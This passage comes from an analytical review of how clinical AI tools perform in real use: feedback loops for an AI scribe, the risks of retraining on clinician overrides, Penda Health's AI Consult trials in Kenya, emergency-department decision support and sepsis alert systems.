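| Recording controls and workflow | 22 | Separate play, pause and stop buttons, and a status display |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | Settings that let users specify the style they want |
| Confused speakers | 8 | Rewritten prompt and new speech-to-text service |

The study lists 19 outcomes of its investigations into complaints. Six were improvements to the software, seven were explanations to users that it was working as designed, four were requests for custom settings, and two were requests for new features. Many complaints therefore reflected a mismatch between the software and what a particular clinician expected, and perhaps no single version would satisfy everyone.

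Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. This is weak evidence that the feedback loop works, although Shah and colleagues treat it as support. The percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The study also does not give monthly visit numbers, so the change does not show how often errors occurred. Error reports may have fallen partly because users learned to work around some faults or because the most frustrated users stopped commenting.

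The tests on stored cases provide a firmer comparison. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours preparing them. For each case, two clinicians independently chose the best and worst of three to five drafts and wrote weighted criteria for a good one. The team accepted a set of criteria only if a language model applied it three times and scored the best draft above the worst each time. Each version of Hyperscribe then produced ten drafts per case, which cost about $3,600 in computing per version.

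| Version | Median score | Score that a quarter of drafts fell below |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| New data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Instructions detected by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median score rose from 84% to 95% overall, but the whole rise came when the team switched to newer language models. In the three versions before the switch, the team tested the same kinds of change that it made in response to complaints, and the medians were no higher than the original version's. Shah and colleagues present the overall rise in their abstract as a result of their programme, but they accept that the newer models probably improved quality more than the prompts or data format did. A company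 that installed those models and ignored every comment might have achieved much the same score.

The score could also fail to reflect real repairs. If the software confuses speakers in 1% of visits, fixing that fault will barely change the median score, and improving the pause button won't change it at all. A developer could test repairs more directly by adding stored cases that resemble each complaint, such as ones in which a patient talks about a relative's illness, and running the old and new versions on them. The general test is still useful for checking that a repair doesn't cause problems elsewhere.

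The study shows that a company can turn clinicians' comments into repairs within three months. It does not report how many wrong entries clinicians left in charts, whether any led to the wrong treatment, or whether patients fared better after the changes. It is still reasonable to infer that correcting an error as serious as a false psychiatric history benefits patients.

### Who reports and who stays silent

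Voluntary feedback can decline after the launch period. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that answers questions from patient records, hospital documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months. Users gave less feedback than in the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

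The later users also used the software less, averaging about three conversations a month, compared with 17 for pilot physicians. People who volunteer for a pilot are probably more interested in the software and know that someone is waiting for their opinion.

A fall in reports can hide a rise in errors, because the number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = uses × error rate × share noticed × share reported

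The number of error reports can fall even when errors increase. Suppose that 10% of the pilot's 482 conversations contained an error, and that physicians noticed half of these errors and reported 40% of those they noticed. The hospital would receive about ten reports from 48 conversations with errors. In routine use, the hospital had about 2,980 conversations a month. If the error rate and the share noticed stayed the same but users reported only 5% of the errors they noticed, the hospital would receive about seven reports a month from 298 conversations with errors. These rates are invented, but a hospital that counts only reports cannot rule them out.

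Clinicians don't report AI errors they have accepted as correct, so automation bias affects feedback as well as decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, clinicians overrode 40 of the AI's 100 errors and accepted the other 60. How much feedback can help depends on why they caught those 40. If every type of error is one that some clinicians catch and others miss, one clinician's report can lead to a fix that protects the others' patients. Fixing all 100 errors this way would raise final accuracy from 89.5% to 95%.

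But if the 40 are obvious errors that clinicians always catch, and the 60 are convincing ones they always miss, fixing the 40 would raise the AI's accuracy from 90% to 94% without improving final decisions. Clinicians would have fewer errors to correct, but they would still wrongly override 5% of the AI's right answers, and the errors that harm patients would remain. Most real systems are probably somewhere between these extremes.

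The clinicians who do report may also be unrepresentative. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the comments in their study came from early adopters and may over-represent enthusiastic users. Clinicians who found Hyperscribe useless might have switched it off instead of commenting. Others may stay silent because they fear blame or doubt that anyone will act. The lack of support that Mingels and Penders found among Dutch clinicians could also discourage reporting, although their interviews were not about reporting.

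The most common complaints aren't necessarily about the most urgent problems. Hyperscribe's users commented on its controls almost three times as often as on its mixing up speakers. Shah and colleagues' scheme for sorting investigations includes the mixing of two patients' data, with an unclear cause, as an example of a complex problem. Even one report of that kind should be handled before complaints about controls, however many there are.

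Reviewing a random sample of outputs avoids relying on volunteers. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, warns that occasional clinician review is likely to miss important failures and that reviewing every message would tire reviewers. It suggests looking for signs that review has changed something, such as new decision thresholds, different responses, or closer agreement between automated and human evaluations. Closer agreement is the least convincing sign because human reviewers may start deferring to the automated rating.

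### Correction with and without retraining

Once a hospital knows about an error, it can correct the individual output or change the model. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, a review from Deakin University in Australia, focuses on this distinction. Its search for research from 2020 to July 2025 found 3,466 records, of which 15 met its narrow criteria covering human involvement, adaptation after launch and interactive explanation. That count does not show how many hospitals have tried to correct their AI. The review reports that earlier research concentrated on clinicians' role in development, such as labelling training data.

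Clinicians can correct a model's inputs or outputs without retraining it. If someone enters a child's weight into a dosing tool as 52 kg instead of 25 kg, the doctor can correct the weight and let the tool recalculate, or change the dose herself. The model stays as the hospital tested it. The correction helps that child immediately but doesn't prevent similar errors for other patients.

In the review's example of retraining, clinicians override wrong drug doses, the software logs their corrections, and the developer trains the model on them. Future patients can then benefit, but the earlier test results no longer describe the model in use. Hyperscribe's team changed the prompts and software around the language model instead of retraining it. Those changes also affected every later patient, so the team had to test them first.

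### How overrides can teach a model the wrong lesson

Retraining on overrides assumes that the clinician was right. In the example of 1,000 cases, clinicians overrode the AI 85 times, correctly in 40 cases and wrongly in 45. A model trained on those overrides would receive more bad corrections than good ones. In the earlier formula's terms, the share of overrides that are right is:

(1 − *p*)·*o* / [(1 − *p*)·*o* + *p*·(1 − *a*)]

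The share of corrections that are right is above one-half only when clinicians catch more errors than they introduce, which is also when their review improves on the AI alone. The share also falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 98% of the time and clinicians behave as before, they make eight correct overrides and 49 wrong ones, so 14% of the corrections are right. Human error also caused nearly half of the disagreements in the quality-measures study that Poursoltan and colleagues describe.

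Training on every final decision, not just the overrides, adds a different problem because the 60 errors that clinicians accepted would be labeled as correct. Overall, 89.5% of the labels would be right, slightly below the AI's existing 90%. Training can average out some random slips, but not habits that many clinicians share. If doctors in a hospital routinely undertreat pain in one group of patients, a model that learns from their corrections will tend to do the same.

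A sensible override can also produce misleading training data. For example, a doctor may dismiss a sepsis alert because treatment has already started. If the software records the dismissal as "no sepsis", the retrained model may rate patients on antibiotics as low risk. Training on patients' outcomes instead does not fully solve this problem, as shown by a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk.

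A safer method is to have independent experts, who don't know which answer came from the AI, decide which corrections are right before the developer uses them. In the example, they could review the 85 overrides and a random sample of 100 of the 915 accepted outputs. That sample would contain six or seven errors on average. Without it, retraining would use only errors that someone had already suspected.

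### Would the system have improved anyway?

Software improves for many reasons, so a fair test would compare the same system with and without structured feedback. Researchers could install it in several clinics and collect clinicians' reports at all of them. At half the clinics, chosen at random, the developer would act on the reports, while the others would receive only routine updates. Independent reviewers would count the errors in a random sample of outputs from each group. The developer could not ethically withhold a repair for a dangerous fault, so the comparison would have to be limited to minor faults or short delays in repair.

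Neither Shah and colleagues nor Yuksel made such a comparison. The Hyperscribe tests come closest because different versions drafted notes for the same cases. But those tests could not show what would have happened in clinics without the comments.

*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports much more impressive figures for Polaris, which telephones patients on behalf of healthcare organisations. The paper comes from Polaris's developer, Hippocratic AI. It describes learning from more than 115 million live interactions and over 500,000 test calls with more than 7,000 clinicians, and reports a clinical safety score of 99.9% across more than 10 million patient calls. If that score is the share of calls without a safety error, about 10,000 calls contained one.

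The paper also compares the main language model alone with the full system, in which more than 30 other models supervise it. The error rate in decisions about passing a patient to a human fell from 7.4% to 0.07%. This comparison measures the effect of the extra models, not of feedback from clinicians. After booking an appointment, Polaris can check the scheduling system to see whether the booking exists. Other systems could copy this kind of feedback, which works even if no patient or clinician complains.

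Many hospitals may have no formal system for clinician feedback whose effects could be tested. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, and his title claims more than it found, since a hospital may have had such a system that the researchers did not mention. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no count.

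Research on monitoring is also limited. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources. About a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations, so a hospital setting up a feedback loop will find more advice than measurements of what works.

### Feedback to clinicians about their own decisions

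Feedback to clinicians has been studied for much longer, though most of the research predates clinical AI. In audit and feedback, someone measures how often a clinician follows a recommended practice, such as avoiding unnecessary antibiotics, and shows the clinician the result. The 2025 update of Noah Ivers and colleagues' Cochrane review included nearly 300 studies and found that the desired practice improved by about six percentage points on average. Effects varied widely, and feedback tended to work better when it came with a plan for improvement.

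Evidence from feedback on antibiotic prescribing is indirect for clinical AI, where the goal is appropriate reliance, which is harder to measure. Some deployments have tried such feedback. One in Kenya gave clinicians individual feedback on their use of a language model, along with other support.

In the running example, a six-point gain in *o*, from 40% to 46%, would mean that clinicians caught 46 errors and introduced 45, bringing final accuracy to 90.1%, just above the AI's own 90%. But it is unclear whether feedback would improve error detection as much as it improves prescribing, because clinicians can choose to prescribe fewer antibiotics but can't notice an error just by deciding to.

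Individual scores would also be unreliable. A doctor who reviews 200 outputs a month from an AI that is right 90% of the time sees about 20 errors. If she catches eight, her score is 40%, but chance could easily put it between 20% and 60%. The hospital would first need to establish the right answer in each case, then either combine several months of results or give feedback to a whole team.

The effect of feedback also depends on which cases it covers. A hospital might tell its doctors only how their overrides turned out, because overrides are easy to find in the logs. In the example, the doctors would learn that 45 of their 85 overrides were wrong and might sensibly decide to defer to the AI more often. They would not learn that they had also accepted 60 of the AI's errors, and deferring more would increase that number.

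## How far do workflow, workload and staff support decide the result?

The Kenyan clinicians who received individual feedback on their use of a language model work for Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda also changed when the model's advice appeared, how much it interrupted, and who was on hand to help clinicians use it. A simple product shows why such changes can matter as much as the model:

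errors corrected = errors made × share flagged × share seen in time × share acted on

Suppose clinicians make 100 errors. The software flags 80% of them, clinicians see 90% of the flags in time, and they act on 40% of the flags they see, so they correct about 29 errors. A model that flagged 90% of errors would raise that to 32. Persuading clinicians to act on 60% of the old model's flags they see would raise it to 43. A vendor's accuracy figures cover only the share of errors the software flags.

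### A button that confident clinicians did not press

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. In February 2024, Penda added a language model called AI Consult to its electronic record. An officer who wanted advice pressed a button, chose a type of advice and read the reply.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, tracked this version across Penda's 16 clinics and interviewed staff. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months, so clinicians still didn't ask for advice in more than half of visits. They rated about a third of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

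Some officers consulted the software only when a case seemed complex or ambiguous. That is a natural way to save time, but a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to consult it. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look for alternatives to software that clinicians must choose to consult.

Use also varied between clinics with the same software. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that, by September 2024, officers used AI Consult in 80.6% of consultations at one clinic and 40.7% at another. The interviews suggest some practical reasons officers might give up on it. The network sometimes failed, the advice included drugs not sold in Kenya, and the model mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. When officers used the tool, they usually chose the summary, which was no longer than a paragraph.

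### Timing the alert

The second version, launched in January 2025, runs without the officer pressing a button (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Whenever an officer finishes a field in the visit record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model GPT-4o. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

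Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Checking each field as the officer finishes it delivers the advice earlier, when the plan is still easy to change.

Other problems came from the interruptions themselves. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of the half-written note, which could produce more red alerts. Officers also paused after each field in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick to show that they could continue. Penda relaxed the rule for missing details of the patient's history because it was producing too many red alerts, but missing vital signs still triggered one.

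Testing before launch did not reveal every fault. When Penda's staff watched consultations at every clinic, they found many replies arrived late because so many officers were using the system at once. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

The colours were informative, but a green result did not rule out treatment errors. Physicians who later reviewed the records found such errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green.

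### Coaching and unresolved alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to about half the clinicians, chosen at random, at each of 15 clinics. Fifty-seven clinicians had it and 49 did not, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits. The software also ran silently on the records of the 49 clinicians without it, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

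Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. At the start, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made hardly any difference to how many problems remained at the end of a visit.

In February, clinicians had little support beyond their initial training. In March, Penda began supporting them more actively. A champion at each clinic, chosen from its strongest clinicians, explained the tool and coached colleagues. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Penda sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

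The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer initial red alerts. The share of their visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some common mistakes. However, support did not reach everyone, and the left-in-red rate rose again towards the end among the least responsive clinicians.

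To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The error rates in the table are for the active phase and are derived from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Rate without AI Consult | Rate with AI Consult | Relative fall in first month | Relative fall in active phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 17% | 32% |
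| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 4% | 13% |

Korom and colleagues credit the active phase with the larger effect. They may be right, but during the first month Penda had also sped up the software and improved its instructions, and clinicians had gained practice. The margins of error are also wide, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the differences between the two periods in diagnosis and treatment. The effect on the choice of tests was slightly larger in the first month. Penda randomised access to the tool but not the coaching, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of the other changes.

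The physicians also judged care only from written records, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, notes by clinicians who had it were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Two deaths during the study show why it matters whether a clinician sees an alert. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have access to the tool. The software was running in the background without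 showing its alerts, and had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

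Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that its true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

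In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But there was no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or in how officers managed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

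### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, slightly against AI Consult, while the adjusted one favours it. The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics, which could happen because the researchers randomised officers, not patients. The AI Consult group had 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at the Pipeline clinic, while the control group had 401 and 585.

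If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, whichever group has more patients at those clinics will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1.0%) |
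| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.8%) |

Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the group without AI does better overall because three-quarters of the AI group attend the clinic where failure is more common. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion, known as Simpson's paradox, by comparing patients at the same clinic. In the Kenyan trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very uncertain.

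Differences between officers may also have contributed. There were only 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each, so a few officers with many failures could change a group's total. Because the adjusted analysis allows for this, it gives the better estimate of the tool's effect, but that estimate is still compatible with no effect.

### What officers did with the red alerts

The family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%. They judged it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% and were neutral about the rest.

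Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Outright refusals can account for at most 232 of the 716 unjustified choices. In at least 484 cases, the officer followed some or all of the advice and the physicians still disagreed with the choice. An officer might, for example, order the missing test but keep the unnecessary antibiotic. You couldn't see this in a log that records only whether someone acknowledged the alert.

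Clinicians in laboratory experiments on automation bias often accept too much of an AI's wrong advice, but the larger problem in these clinics was that officers acted on too little good advice. The rate at which they followed right advice, *a* in the earlier formula, was low. We cannot tell from this sample how often they overrode wrong advice, because so little of the advice was wrong. The sample also contains no cases in which the software should have raised a red alert but didn't.

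### Why the two Kenyan studies seem to disagree

The 2025 study and the 2026 trial agree where they measured similar things, although the first is usually read as a success and the second as a disappointment. Reviewers in both found better records with AI Consult, but neither study found a clear effect on how patients fared. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool told Penda that they weren't feeling better after about a week, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

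Reducing errors may not measurably improve patients' health, because most of these errors don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks. In the 2025 study, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the control group's visits, but treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the trial. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover. The harm, such as drug-resistant bacteria, may come later or affect someone else.

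Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable sign of good care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinician who correctly refuses an antibiotic could therefore score worse on an outcome that counts return visits.

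Staff support may also explain some of the difference. The trial's researchers added no incentives or enforcement to encourage officers to use the tool, because they wanted to test it under routine conditions. They accept that uneven use may have weakened its effect. Penda's champions and habits from the active phase may have persisted, but neither study measured how much.

The control group may also have benefited from the earlier study. Penda's first rollout ended four days before the trial began, and about half of the clinicians in it had used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks. Random assignment would probably have put many of them in the trial's control group. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as the fall in first-time red alerts suggests, they would have made fewer of them even without the tool, and the trial would understate the tool's benefit to clinicians who have never used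 it.

A larger trial could show whether there is a modest benefit, but it would be expensive. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death could take more than 100,000 patients.

### Use falls during a shift

Clinicians are under more time pressure in an emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. For four weeks, doctors in one emergency unit could use SHAKED while a parallel unit worked as usual. The study included 1,138 patients.

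Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the system, though this could be due to chance.

Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. A doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

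Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but that is an interpretation. Later in a shift, a doctor may also have more patients waiting, a handover to prepare, or patients whose plans are already settled. Testing the fatigue explanation would require measuring tiredness and workload separately from time on shift. Fatigue during a shift also doesn't explain why use fell from week to week, unless shifts were getting longer. Doctors may have lost interest once the system was no longer new, or decided that it rarely gave useful information.

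Doctors abandoned the system less in cases that involved a radiology consultation, where the odds that they used it were about three times as high as in other cases. Selective use can be sensible if doctors know which cases need help, but Penda's first version showed the risk of leaving that choice to them.

Rambam Health Care Campus in Israel has an emergency system called Shaked, apparently the same one. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026) describes it as helping to reduce waiting times, and Technion UK (2026) quotes a prediction that waits would shorten significantly. Even a system that gives good advice is unlikely to shorten waits if doctors stop opening it.

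### Sepsis alerts and the doctors who answer them

Two machine-learning systems for detecting sepsis are often cited as evidence that such alerts save lives. One of them, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), ran at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the US. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and issued 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

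In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis at these hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that antibiotics came 1.85 hours sooner.

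These figures compare patients whose doctors responded promptly with patients whose doctors did not. They don't compare hospitals with and without TREWS. A doctor can confirm an alert more quickly when the symptoms are typical, the ward is quiet and the patient has no other serious problem. Such patients may be more likely to survive anyway. At Johns Hopkins, doctors were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when key symptoms were absent, when the patient was more severely ill in general, and in the evening or at night.

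An invented example shows how large a misleading difference this could create. Suppose an alert has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 500 have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 500 have unusual symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors respond promptly to 80% of the typical cases and 50% of the unusual ones.

| | Typical cases | Unusual cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
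| Prompt response | 400 | 250 | 90 of 650 | 13.8% |
| Late or no response | 100 | 250 | 60 of 350 | 17.1% |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower with a prompt response even though the alert does nothing. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which should remove much of this bias, but no adjustment can account for factors missing from the record, such as how busy the doctor was. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the work as a trial that showed reduced mortality. That is too strong, since nobody randomised the alerts or the responses.

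The other system, COMPOSER, is a deep-learning model whose developers introduced it in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. In 2024, Aaron Boussina and colleagues compared patients with sepsis before and after the launch. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%, and more patients received the recommended package of sepsis care. This design avoids comparing doctors who acted promptly with those who acted slowly. But as in any before-and-after study, other changes over time could also explain the improvement, and the earlier period included part of the covid-19 pandemic.

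*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but any bias in those studies would carry over into the pooled result.

Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies, only three of which measured the effects of machine-learning alerts in real care. One was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The difference narrowed to 5.5 percentage points by three hours, perhaps because doctors without the alert were catching up.

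The strongest result comes from CONCERN, a system that monitors patients for deterioration in general. It estimates risk partly from how nurses chart, since a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reported a trial that randomised whole hospital units. In units with CONCERN, the risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common. The extra transfers suggest that staff acted on the warnings. A reduction in deaths this large needs to be replicated elsewhere, but because the units were randomised, it cannot be explained by prompt doctors happening to have healthier patients.

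### Alert burden, staffing and local champions

An alert competes with every other alert for a clinician's attention. TREWS flagged about 7% of visits, while Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of stays in the Michigan test. Clinicians confirmed more than one in three of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, while about one in eight of Epic's were right. These accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, but a clinician would have had less reason to ignore TREWS. In 2023, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

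After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS set the version at one hospital to send alerts only once there was a sign of organ damage. Earlier alerts would have given doctors more time, but doctors who cannot yet see anything wrong with a patient may dismiss an alert and pay less attention to the next one. Penda accepted a similar trade-off when it stopped issuing red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history.

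A little extra effort can stop advice from reaching the person who needs it. *Bridging the Gap* describes a pilot in a Canadian emergency department where patients entered their symptoms on a tablet. The software could not exchange data with the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print its output and hand it to the doctor, which did not always happen. In the hospital pilot that Yuksel describes, the icon for starting the language model was missing from some patients' records in the first week. Eighteen of the 28 physicians still used the system daily, but five gave up after trying it.

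Advice also takes time to act on. In Penda's 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Penda handles about 1,000 visits a day, so an extra 3.4 minutes for each would take 57 hours of clinicians' time a day, or about seven eight-hour shifts. In the later trial, the median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because officers had become faster or because the researchers measured time differently. A clinic with no spare staff would need to know whether the advice lengthens its own visits before relying on clinicians to answer every alert.

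The evidence on champions and coaching is mostly indirect. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that successful adoption was more consistently associated with links to the patient record, fit with workflow and involvement of clinicians than with the model's accuracy. But only eight of the studies tested a system live or prospectively, and such associations do not establish cause. Clinicians helped to design TREWS, but it also had different training data and a different definition of sepsis from Epic's model, so comparing the two does not establish that clinicians' involvement explains the difference in results.

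Coaching could also do harm if it persuades clinicians to follow bad advice. Penda judged its clinicians by how often they cleared red alerts, which works only while nearly all the alerts are right. Suppose coaching raises the share of alerts that clinicians follow from 40% to 60%, for right and wrong alerts alike. If 92% of alerts are right, clinicians would follow 184 more right alerts and 16 more wrong ones for every 1,000 alerts. If only 12% were right, as with Epic's model in Michigan, they would follow 24 more right alerts and 176 more wrong ones.

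A hospital network could test staff support directly by giving every clinic the same software and randomly choosing half of them to also receive champions, coaching and individual feedback. Penda already records which alerts its clinicians leave unresolved, so a trial there could measure the effect on their response within a few months. The trial should also count the bad alerts that clinicians follow, because the left-in-red rate would fall whether the alerts they followed were good or bad.
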